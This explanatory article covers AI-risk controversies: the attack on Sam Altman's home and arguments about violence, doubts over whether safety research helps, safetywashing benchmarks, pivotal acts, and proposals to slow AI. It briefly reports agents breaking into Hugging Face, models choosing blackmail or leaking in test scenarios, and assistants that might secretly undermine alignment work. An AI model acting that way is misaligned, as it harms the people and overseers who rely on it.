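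These predictions are plausible, but no data support them. The writer left out the best case for the other side, fearing that people would quote it out of context. As a reader pointed out, people who support terrorism are also unlikely to come forward to correct mistakes in such an article. The taboo on defending violence is worth having, but it means that bad arguments against violence receive less criticism than other bad arguments.

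At least one of the article's predictions looks too strong, namely that a single violent act would brand the whole movement as extremist, probably permanently. Five months after the attack on Altman's home, a senator was demanding a ban on superintelligence and Amodei was calling for a global slowdown.

Yudkowsky also writes that "statistics show" nonviolent movements are more successful, but he cites none. The best-known figures come from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's book *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), which compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. About 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. But those campaigns aimed to overthrow a government or win independence, which is very different from seeking a law on AI.

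Laboratory studies are more directly relevant. Orazani and colleagues (2021) combined experiments in which people read news articles about protests. Reading about nonviolent protest modestly improved people's opinion of the cause, while reading about violent protest had no clear effect. One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that successful movements tend to hide or excuse their past violence, and that few academics want to publish a paper saying that violence works. The research gives no good reason to expect violence to help, but its support for the claim that violence always backfires is weaker.

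### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. It set fire to an exterior gate, but no one was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards.

Federal prosecutors allege that he travelled to California to kill the chief executive of an AI company, and that he threatened to burn down the company's headquarters and kill anyone inside. He carried a document that argued against AI and called for the killing of AI executives and investors, according to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office. The criminal complaint doesn't name Altman or OpenAI, but Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reports that both confirmed they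 were the targets.

California prosecutors charged him with two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard at the house. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case a property crime at most, according to El Nuevo Día's *Acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI* (2026). On 5 May he pleaded not guilty to the state charges. Ward said that he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger of AI, and attributed his actions to "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm". WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that the judge granted her request for a mental health evaluation. He is presumed innocent unless convicted.

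Officials and campaigners condemned the attack. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that "violence cannot be the norm for expressing disagreement". The federal prosecutor for the district said he would treat it as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy by force. Yudkowsky wrote that all leaders of the campaign against extinction were begging supporters not to be violent, and that he wanted Altman to live without fear of "fire in the night". Altman published a photograph of his husband and son, hoping to evoke empathy. He also wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty Plea* (2026).

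The attack did not stop OpenAI's work. Three months later, the company was running tens of thousands of agents in the test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Predictable force and private violence

Yudkowsky wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence everywhere, and he admits such a ban would ultimately rest on force. In 2023 he wrote in Time magazine that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Some of his opponents say this is no different from calling for bombings.

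In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, written after the attack on Altman's home, he answers that people can predict and avoid a well-run state's use of force. That force comes from a few known sources whose rules anyone can learn. A taxpayer knows that nobody will come for her if she pays. Under a treaty, a country building a forbidden data center would likewise know what might happen and could stop. But a private attacker can appear at any time with demands of his own, and obeying him gives no protection from the next attacker.

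Private violence also makes a ban harder to achieve, because it frightens the people who would have to agree to the ban. A ban has to apply in every country, since a superintelligence built in any one country could kill people everywhere. Rival governments would therefore have to trust one another, and voters would have to support them.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers agreed that predictable force is better than arbitrary force but denied that state force is always predictable. One pointed to the English Civil War, in which Parliament fought Charles I because he was breaking the established rules. Another, who lives in Russia, said that some Russian laws are so broad that everyone breaks them, which lets the government punish anyone it likes. Yudkowsky had limited his claim to well-functioning states and conceded that laws can be unjust. But a worldwide ban would also depend on governments like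 Russia's, and their enforcement might not be predictable.

Another reader asked, "And when the Law refuses to act?" and pointed to the money that technology companies spend on lobbying. Someone replied that governments regard AI as a military priority and would protect it, so defeating them by force would be much harder than winning a vote.

One critic argued that governments restrict dangerous technologies only after seeing the harm. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 came after Hiroshima and the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the agreement to protect the ozone layer came after scientists had shown that certain chemicals were destroying it. If superintelligence gives no clear warning before it kills everyone, a law may come too late. This is a serious objection to relying on law, but it doesn't make private violence effective. People whose government refuses to act can still protest, strike,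 sue, vote, refuse to work on AI or reveal what their employer is doing.

### Why "it wouldn't work" says too little

After the attack, some people asked whether terrorism would be justified if it worked. According to one of his readers, Yudkowsky denied having said that it would be and linked to an essay called *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he explains that he focuses on whether violence works because some people would not believe him if he said that campaigners are too moral to attack anyone, but everyone can understand that a campaigner won't do something that would hurt the cause.

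Other safety advocates thought this was not enough and said plainly that trying to murder Altman was evil. The same reader noticed that a long argument about whether terrorism works makes ordinary people nervous, because they expect a decent person to say that terrorism is wrong. If someone discusses its effectiveness instead, they wonder what else that person might judge only by whether it works.

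They have good reason to be nervous. If murder is wrong only because it wouldn't work, its wrongness depends on a forecast. People who argue about AI often disagree about forecasts, and an attacker who rejected this one would have no other reason to stop.

Expected-value reasoning without moral limits would permit almost anything when extinction is at stake. A one-in-a-million chance of saving 8 billion people is worth 8,000 lives in expectation, and a confused person can easily persuade himself that some killing has such a chance. An optimist who expects AI to prevent nearly all of the world's 62 million deaths a year could likewise claim that a one-in-a-million chance of bringing it forward by a year was worth 62 lives, and use that to justify attacking a safety campaigner. A firm prohibition on killing protects everyone from other people's mistakes, whereas a rule that let people kill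 whenever their own estimates favoured it would let the two sides kill each other.

A rule against violence protects people from their own errors. Someone who concludes that he has to kill a stranger to save the world should suspect his reasoning, because nearly everyone who has reached such a conclusion has been wrong. Many people also hold that a person has a right not to be murdered, even if someone else calculates that the killing would do more good than harm.

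One reader compared action against AI companies with self-defence. The law generally allows force in self-defence only if the threat is immediate and force is necessary to stop it. A disputed forecast about what several companies may build over the coming years meets neither condition.

The reader who noticed the nervousness was not sure that ordinary morality holds in every extreme case, but thought it might, because the end of the world would be one of the times when people most needed to trust each other.

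### Cause, foreseeability and blame

If warnings about extinction contributed to the attack, the people who issued them might share responsibility for it. Abrams (2026), an extremism researcher at George Washington University, argues in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* that such language may be making political violence worse. She thinks people who expect the end of the world are more willing to take extreme action. She cites the Islamic State's use of prophecy and the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, who killed people to resist modern technology. She also notes that Moreno-Gama had told podcast reporters before the attack that AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race". She wants AI leaders to be open about the risks but to base what they say on facts rather than fear.

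Abrams also cites a poll in which nearly 40 percent of Americans said they were living in the end times. The poll is weak support for her argument, because that share is roughly 100 million adults and hardly any of them have attacked anyone. Apocalyptic belief therefore can't be enough to make people violent.

The dispute is easier to judge if people separate three claims that they tend to run together.

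The first is whether warnings about extinction caused the attack, in the sense that it wouldn't have happened without them. That is possible, since the accused man's alleged writings mentioned "impending extinction". But the attack also might not have happened if OpenAI didn't exist, or if the man hadn't been in a mental health crisis, as his lawyer says he was. Altman suggested that a critical profile of him in The New Yorker may have played a part. An attack can have many causes in this sense, including some that nobody should be blamed for.

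Whether a speaker can foresee violence is a separate question. If 100 million people hear a warning and each has a one-in-100-million chance of reacting violently, there is about a 63 percent chance of at least one attack. Anyone who warns a whole country about something terrible, or campaigns about abortion, immigration or war, can foresee that someone might attack, but not necessarily who or when. A speaker who publishes an executive's address, or encourages a follower who has talked about violence, can foresee much more.

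To blame a speaker, critics need to show that the speaker did something wrong. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US government can punish advocacy of violence only if the speaker intends to provoke immediate lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. People can deserve moral blame for less, for example if they exaggerate, describe particular people as fair targets, or fail to condemn violence when their followers might listen. A company can answer the claim that its work could kill everyone, but calling its employees murderers adds no evidence and gives an unstable listener somebody to hate.

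Yudkowsky accepts that leaders should ask their supporters to behave, but says nobody can expect this to work every time, because some people in any large population are mentally ill. He rejects the charge that criticising AI amounts to "stochastic terrorism", meaning speech that makes violence by some unknown person more likely. He argues that if people withheld warnings whenever a listener might turn violent, everyone could die because nobody dared to mention the danger.

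This defence works only if the danger is real enough to be worth mentioning. A public health official who truthfully reports that a hospital's surgeons are killing patients isn't to blame if someone attacks a surgeon, but an official who made up the report would be. People who think extinction is a serious possibility therefore see the warnings as a duty, while people who think it is a fantasy see them as reckless, so the two groups can agree about every fact of the attack and still disagree about who shares the blame.

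Taunts are easier to judge because they don't inform anyone. Yudkowsky reproduces posts in which opponents of AI regulation seem to goad worried people into violence, and argues that the opponents do this because an attack would help their side. He may have read too much into some of the posts, since a reader told him that one was a joke making the same point as his essay. Whatever a person thinks about the risk from AI, telling frightened people that they would attack someone if they were sincere does no good and could get somebody killed.

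## Why the same safety work can look helpful or harmful

Some people who have made a career of preventing AI from killing everyone think their colleagues are making that outcome more likely. Raymond Arnold observed that reasonable people can rate the same project anywhere from "highly net positive" to "highly net negative". This is sign uncertainty, or doubt about whether an effort to reduce a risk lowers or raises it.

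Disagreements about AI safety projects are harder to settle than those about most charities, because donors may disagree about whether a project helps or harms. Two donors who disagree about how many lives a mosquito net saves still both think nets help, so they can compromise on how many to buy. A donor who thinks a safety project brings extinction closer has no reason to accept a smaller version of it, and might pay to have it stopped.

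### A technique that may not carry over

Suppose the risk of extinction from AI is 20 percent, and researchers have a new technique for making AI systems follow instructions. If the technique still works on far more capable systems, it cuts the risk to 15 percent. If it doesn't, it raises the risk to 22 percent, because companies trust their systems more and deploy them sooner.

Let q be the probability that the technique carries over to those systems. It then removes 5 percentage points of risk with probability q and adds 2 points with probability 1 − q, so it helps on balance if

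5q > 2(1 − q).

This is true when q is above 2/7, or about 29 percent.

A funder who puts q at 20 percent calculates that the technique would raise the risk from 20 to 20.6 percent. One who puts q at 40 percent calculates that it would lower the risk from 20 to 19.2 percent. With 8 billion people alive, the first expects the project to cause 48 million deaths, and the second expects it to prevent 64 million. The two funders have the same p(doom), the same values and the same estimates of what success and failure would do.

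The threshold also depends on how much harm a failed technique does. If failure raised the risk to only 21 percent, the threshold would be about 17 percent and both funders would pay for the work. If failure raised it to 25 percent, the threshold would be 50 percent and neither funder would.

Both funders should want to know whether the technique carries over before anyone relies on it. If they could find out, and drop the technique if it failed, the first would expect a reduction of 1 point and the second a reduction of 2. But the only conclusive test requires building a system far more capable than today's, which is the danger they are worried about.

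### Aligning today's models

Arnold had heard this argument about real alignment research. Some people think current methods will stop working after what Nate Soares calls the "sharp left turn", when an AI system's abilities rapidly increase and its good behaviour doesn't persist. Until then, those methods make AI easier and more profitable to deploy, perhaps in ways people can't control.

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind those people prefer. Researchers who worried about alignment, including Paul Christiano, helped develop the method, and OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT. People who think the method taught developers how to control AI can count it as a success, but it can look like a disaster to those who think it mainly started a commercial race.

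Combining several safety techniques adds less protection if they can all fail for the same reason. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines seven conditions that could make many techniques fail at once. For example, many techniques depend on people or AI systems judging a model's work, which helps little if judging the work is about as hard as doing it. If three techniques each have a 30 percent chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 2.7 percent. If they share one weakness, that chance could be as high as 30 percent.

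*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, reports that safety training made agents much less vulnerable than growth in general capability would predict. This is a good reason to think the work helps today's agents, but it is weak evidence about q, because nobody has tried the same training on a superintelligence.

Safety methods that don't carry over to superintelligence could still help indirectly. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith says his best hope for aligning superintelligence is some mixture of luck and help from less capable AI systems, which might do the necessary research. Today's methods would then need to work only on those assistants. But he expects people to struggle to check the assistants' work, and thinks some assistants might secretly undermine it. He calls the plan "nowhere near good enough", although he considers it more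 promising than its prominent critics do.

Barnett and colleagues, who think developers get more or less what they train for, would presumably put q much higher than Soares does.

### Reading a model's internal workings

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside an AI model, for instance whether it is planning to deceive its users. Dario Amodei argued in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that researchers are in a race to understand AI systems before those systems become overwhelmingly powerful.

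But people who understand a model better can also build a more capable one. In 2022, the designers of H3, a language model architecture, used test tasks that drew on Anthropic's interpretability research. Arnold had heard people argue that interpretability research helps capabilities most when it is good, and that a great deal of it might be needed before the safety benefits outweigh this effect.

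The value of one year's safety research can depend on what happens in later years. Suppose each year of research adds 0.3 percentage points to the risk of extinction by speeding up AI, and that after five years researchers can reliably catch deceptive models, which removes 3 points. Five years of work then lowers the risk by 1.5 points, but three years followed by a loss of funding raises it by 0.9. Two funders could accept all these numbers and still disagree about paying for the first year, because one doubts that the research will continue for five years.

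Researchers could reduce the harm by withholding results that mainly help to build stronger models. However, it isn't always obvious in advance which results will do that, and withholding them would also keep them from safety researchers elsewhere.

### Joining a company to make it safer

In November 2025 Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic to help write the document describing how its model Claude should behave. In the same post, he gave a double-digit probability that the technology Anthropic and its competitors are building will destroy humanity's entire future. He also wrote that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that a wiser world would not let any of them develop superintelligence yet.

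Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a leading AI company can study the newest models, publish evidence of danger, set an example for others and support regulation with some authority. He weighs this against Anthropic's part in speeding up the AI race and the chance that it might itself build the system that causes human extinction. When he imagines a world without Anthropic, it seems worse to him, but he is less sure than he would like to be, even allowing for the "sign-uncertainty" (doubt about whether an action helps or harms) that he thinks affects most action on AI.

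That thought experiment is hard because, as he points out, it requires deciding what Anthropic's staff would be doing if the company didn't exist. If they would have gone to a less careful company, Anthropic looks good, but if they would have advised governments or worked for independent research groups, its existence may have weakened those who could hold AI companies to account.

Whether the company does good is also not decisive for him. Someone who joins a harmful organisation will usually add to the harm, but a particular job there may still reduce it. He thinks several safety researchers he knows are reducing harm at organisations he trusts less than Anthropic.

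One reader replied that Carlsmith's post sounded like "a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and that he should campaign for an international treaty instead. Another thought Carlsmith had simply weighed the same objections differently. Ten months later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he thought it was gambling with people's lives. Carlsmith and Coxon both consider the danger grave, so a survey that measured only how large they think the risk is would miss most of their disagreement.

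Much of the case for working inside a company depends on what it will do when safety becomes expensive. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race, and wishes he were more confident that it would. He is wary of any argument that relies on the company crippling its own business. A reader asked whether investors would replace Amodei if he tried to pull the company out. Another answered that a trust set up to protect the company's mission controlled three of the five board seats as of late 2024, but that a large enough majority of shareholders might be able to change the trust.

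### Safetywashing

Funders could avoid some bad grants if they could measure whether a technique makes AI safer, but many safety tests partly measure general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines its title as presenting work as safety research when it doesn't improve safety more than it improves everything else. The researchers gave 26 chat models a general capability score based on tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked how closely that score correlated with the models' results on safety tests. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means the most capable models are the least safe.

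| Test | What a high score should show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups equally | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
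| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. By this standard, the first three safety tests in the table also count as capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests they examined largely tracked general capability, so a company could improve its scores on those tests just by training a larger model.

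A property with a high correlation can still be valuable, since everyone would like AI systems to repeat fewer falsehoods. But if larger models will have the property anyway, paying for research on it achieves little. In the invented example, suppose growth in capability alone would have produced four of the technique's five points. The technique then adds only one point, and the probability that it carries over must exceed 2/3 to justify the same 2-point harm.

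This can happen without anyone lying. Ren and colleagues say that companies report such scores to look responsible, that researchers describe ordinary work as safety research to win grants, and that people assume anything a famous safety researcher publishes must be about safety. They left interpretability out of their analysis because it had no well-established tests, so their method can't settle the dispute over whether interpretability helps.

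The models in that study are now old, but newer work finds a similar problem. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Results on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to one another. More capable models did worse on the tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour. The pattern held for models from before and after October 2024.

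In one bias test, the model is given the information that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on this test was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests. Yet companies often publish only this bias result with a new model.

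The pattern is less clear for AI agents. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models and found that those with higher scores on knowledge tests were also better at completing ordinary tasks (a correlation of 0.60). But knowledge scores were almost unrelated to resisting jailbreaks (0.08), and models with higher scores were more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios. These last two relationships changed when the researchers added newer models, so neither is firm.

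Incompetence can also improve a model's safety score. AgentHarm, one of the tests that Wang and colleagues used, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails looks safer than one that succeeds. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored safest of the 18 models on this test. On another test, in which models judge records of what agents did, it recognised only 4 percent of the harmless records as harmless. A funder might choose a technique based on one of these scores and reject it based on the other.

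### Pivotal acts

A pivotal act is a single decisive action by one actor that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI. The reasoning is that one careful company can't save anyone by aligning its own AI if a careless company builds an unaligned one a year later. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky used the example of an AI system that destroys the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. He used it to show how much power such an act would take and did not propose it as a plan.

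Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that even planning a pivotal act does harm. If a company intends to disable its competitors' computers, those competitors and their governments have reason to fear it. They may respond by working faster and in secret, which makes it harder to agree on limits. Critch thought that many institutions acting together could achieve the same result with less conflict.

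The model from the start of this dispute applies here, but the possible benefit is larger. Suppose a successful act would cut the risk from 20 to 5 percent, and a failed plan would raise it to 22 percent by alarming rivals. The plan is then worthwhile if it has more than about a 12 percent chance of success. If a failed plan would instead raise the risk to 30 percent, it needs more than a 40 percent chance. Supporters tend to focus on how much a successful act could achieve, while critics tend to focus on how rivals would react long before anyone could carry it out.

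Keeping the plan secret might avoid the reaction, but secrets leak, and a company that hides its intentions looks more threatening once people find out. Arnold notes that some critics attribute the interest in pivotal acts to trauma or a dislike of politics. Even if they were right, they couldn't conclude from that whether an act would work.

### The climb to Armageddon

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne take sign uncertainty furthest in their paper *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. With the chalk she will climb higher before she falls, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones. A kind onlooker should therefore refuse her the chalk.

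They apply this to AI with four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point. They define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures make AI likely to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

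If all four premises are true, people shouldn't take such safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, because the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is implausible. They challenge people who work on AI safety to say which premise they reject.

The first premise is the easiest to doubt, because safety work might prevent the failure altogether. If the chance of a disaster is 1 percent every year, there is a 63 percent chance of at least one within a century. But if the chance starts at 1 percent and halves each year, the chance of one ever happening stays below 2 percent. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and equipment, which limits how reliable it can be. They add that preventing every disaster takes near-perfect precision, whereas a powerful system can cause one almost at random. These are good reasons to expect safety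 to be difficult, but they don't show that failure is certain.

Two of these philosophers later defended a similarly pessimistic view of alignment. Replying to critics who think humanity could survive by aligning very powerful AI, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne maintain, among other things, that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones.

If only deaths matter, the second premise stops being true once an AI system can kill everyone. A stronger system couldn't kill more people, so anything that delays AI failure gives 8 billion people more time to live. Cappelen and colleagues accept that if there is a maximum level of damage, their argument applies only until AI gets near it. They doubt there is one, because an AI system could also enslave and torture people forever.

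The third premise applies to techniques that help companies sell more capable systems, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. It doesn't apply to every safety measure, since a pause in AI development, for example, would keep capabilities at their current level.

The argument also works only if an early failure prevents a later one. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this problem with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village means that the first successful attack would hit a larger place, but that is no reason to let the village be destroyed, since the town and the city are in danger either way. They reply that destroying the village might lead the town to protect itself. A small AI disaster might likewise frighten governments into action.

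How much this matters depends on the probabilities. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 percent, and an early disaster would have a 10 percent chance of leading governments to remove that risk. Letting the disaster happen would then lower the risk by 2 percentage points. Safety work that prevents the disaster but lowers the risk of extinction by 3 points is better than letting the disaster happen, while work that lowers it by only 1 point is worse. Cappelen and colleagues assume that a failure is certain, which leaves little room for work that lowers the risk by more than the disaster would. The 10,000 deaths barely affect this calculation, but many people would refuse on moral grounds to leave out a safeguard in the hope of a useful disaster.

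Cappelen and colleagues also allow that their argument may not apply to some safety measures. Handles fixed to the rock might be a great idea even though they would help the climber go higher, because she would be less likely to fall and could grab one if she did. Strong security around an AI company's test systems could work the same way, since it makes a break-out less likely and limits the damage if one happens. A technique that only makes a model seem more trustworthy to customers is more like chalk.

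## Disagreement over slowing or regulating AI development

People who doubt that technical safety work helps can still want AI development to slow down, because a slowdown doesn't give companies a more attractive product to sell. Their case needs five premises:

1. AI poses a substantial risk.
2. Extra time would reduce that risk.
3. Companies and governments can make a slowdown hold, including across borders.
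4. A slowdown would cost less than it saves.
5. People can trust whoever enforces it with that much power.

Anyone who rejects a single premise can reject the conclusion, so opponents of a slowdown may have entirely different reasons for opposing it. President Trump seems to dispute three of the five premises. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, he has played down wider worries about AI, argued that China could catch up, and warned that strict rules could slow American progress.

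Whether the risk is substantial is a question of fact. Marc Andreessen and those who see AI as a powerful but normal technology think people exaggerate it. But someone can believe the risk is substantial without expecting extinction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars and would grow as AI became more powerful.

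The dispute over the downsides of slowing AI is largely about values. Two people with identical forecasts can disagree because one cares more about patients who would die waiting for a treatment, or about keeping the United States ahead of China. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, acknowledges that delay can do harm.

Most of the argument since September 2026 has been about whether extra time would help, whether a slowdown would hold, and who would be in charge of it.

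### What the extra time is for

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading laboratory stopped. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later.

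Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody knew how to use the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them to learn about alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two before they reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. A supporter of the 2023 letter calling for a pause could answer that legislators could have used the time even if researchers couldn't.

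The dispute over whether slowing AI development would help is factual, and both optimists and pessimists can consider a slowdown pointless. Suppose AI will become dangerous in 24 months and a slowdown would add 12. If researchers need 18 months to learn how to control it, they will succeed without the slowdown. If they need 30 months, the slowdown gives them enough time, and if they need ten years, it only postpones the disaster. An optimist such as Yann LeCun, who expects safety measures to keep up, and a pessimist such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide ban, could both think that one extra year would make little difference.

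Amodei's hope depends on people being able to build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people can't build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find out.

Musk supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying "Dario is right". But he added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Amodei's two reasons for slowing down were recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, and the attack on Hugging Face. Withholding a model keeps it away from criminals but does not prevent recursive self-improvement,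 because a company can use an unreleased model for that.

### Whether a slowdown would hold

A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to let outside evaluators into his company too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed with the call. None of the supporters said how fast development should go. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan.

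AI companies kept releasing new models. The Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* says that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI described their aim as moderating the pace of development rather than stopping it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November.

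On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. No incident had prompted the delay, but he wanted at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Freedom Bunker reports that he called the delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

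By those figures, six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. The extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September would use up all of it. His plan therefore depends on China slowing down too or the United States widening its lead. He wants safety talks with China, and he wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and stop people there from using data centers elsewhere.

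These aims interfere with each other. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called his proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A government is likely to distrust an offer of joint restraint that comes with an export ban. The White House did agree with China in September on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but the hotline doesn't limit the pace of AI development.

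Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). These are separate objections. A pause is infeasible if rivals would ignore it, and undesirable if it would do more harm than good even when everyone complied. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour a pause that included every relevant country, since the answer would show which objection he relies on.

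In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon were both able to sign it partly because such a short text left open how the ban would be enforced, so signatories could imagine different enforcers.

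### Who would be in charge

Objections to who would enforce a slowdown or regulation are about trust and don't depend on the size of the risk. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes the dangers worse but doesn't want the industry to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to slow. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, distrusts the state instead. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei spent pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would hold its kill switch.

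Some pressure came from employees of AI companies, who published an open letter about "pacing the frontier" in July 2026. Amodei linked to the letter when he took up the phrase.

Trump responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed on 29 September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that under the accord each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for the whole system. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

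The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It names no common auditor or standard testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can choose its own. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models, which is probably why Huang and Trump could sign the same document as Amodei. Basu (2026) sums up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was more positive, saying in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) that the audits should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended.

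Several Democrats in Congress thought Amodei had asked for too little in September. Ro Khanna demanded a stop to self-improving AI and criminal penalties for companies whose systems break the law. Ted Lieu asked whether Amodei would certify that he could turn his models off, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Lieu's question is useful because engineers can test the answer, at least for present models.

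By the end of November, Amodei wanted binding law. He wrote that the public would be in danger if even one company backed away from its voluntary promises. The table compares his proposals with the others.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | How it would bind |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, for at least six months | Voluntarily, or by government moratorium |
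| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Superintelligence, until scientists and the public accept it | A ban, with no method given |
| Amodei, September 2026 | The pace of progress, with no figure | Companies and governments coordinate |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No limit on pace; controls and audits only | Voluntarily |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Use of a new model to improve later ones for 60 to 90 days, and models that outrun their safeguards | Federal law |
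| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligence, permanently | Federal law |

Amodei's legislation would also require companies to assess risks before training models or using them internally, submit to outside testing, and admit permanent evaluators. Greg Casar, who wrote the bill in the last row with Senator Bernie Sanders, replied, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

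InfoCom adds that Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules than the federal ones, and wants people to be able to sue AI companies even when the companies have complied with every rule. A company seeking regulatory capture would normally want the opposite on both points. This doesn't address Le Pogam's view that large companies can afford the lawyers to shape any rule.

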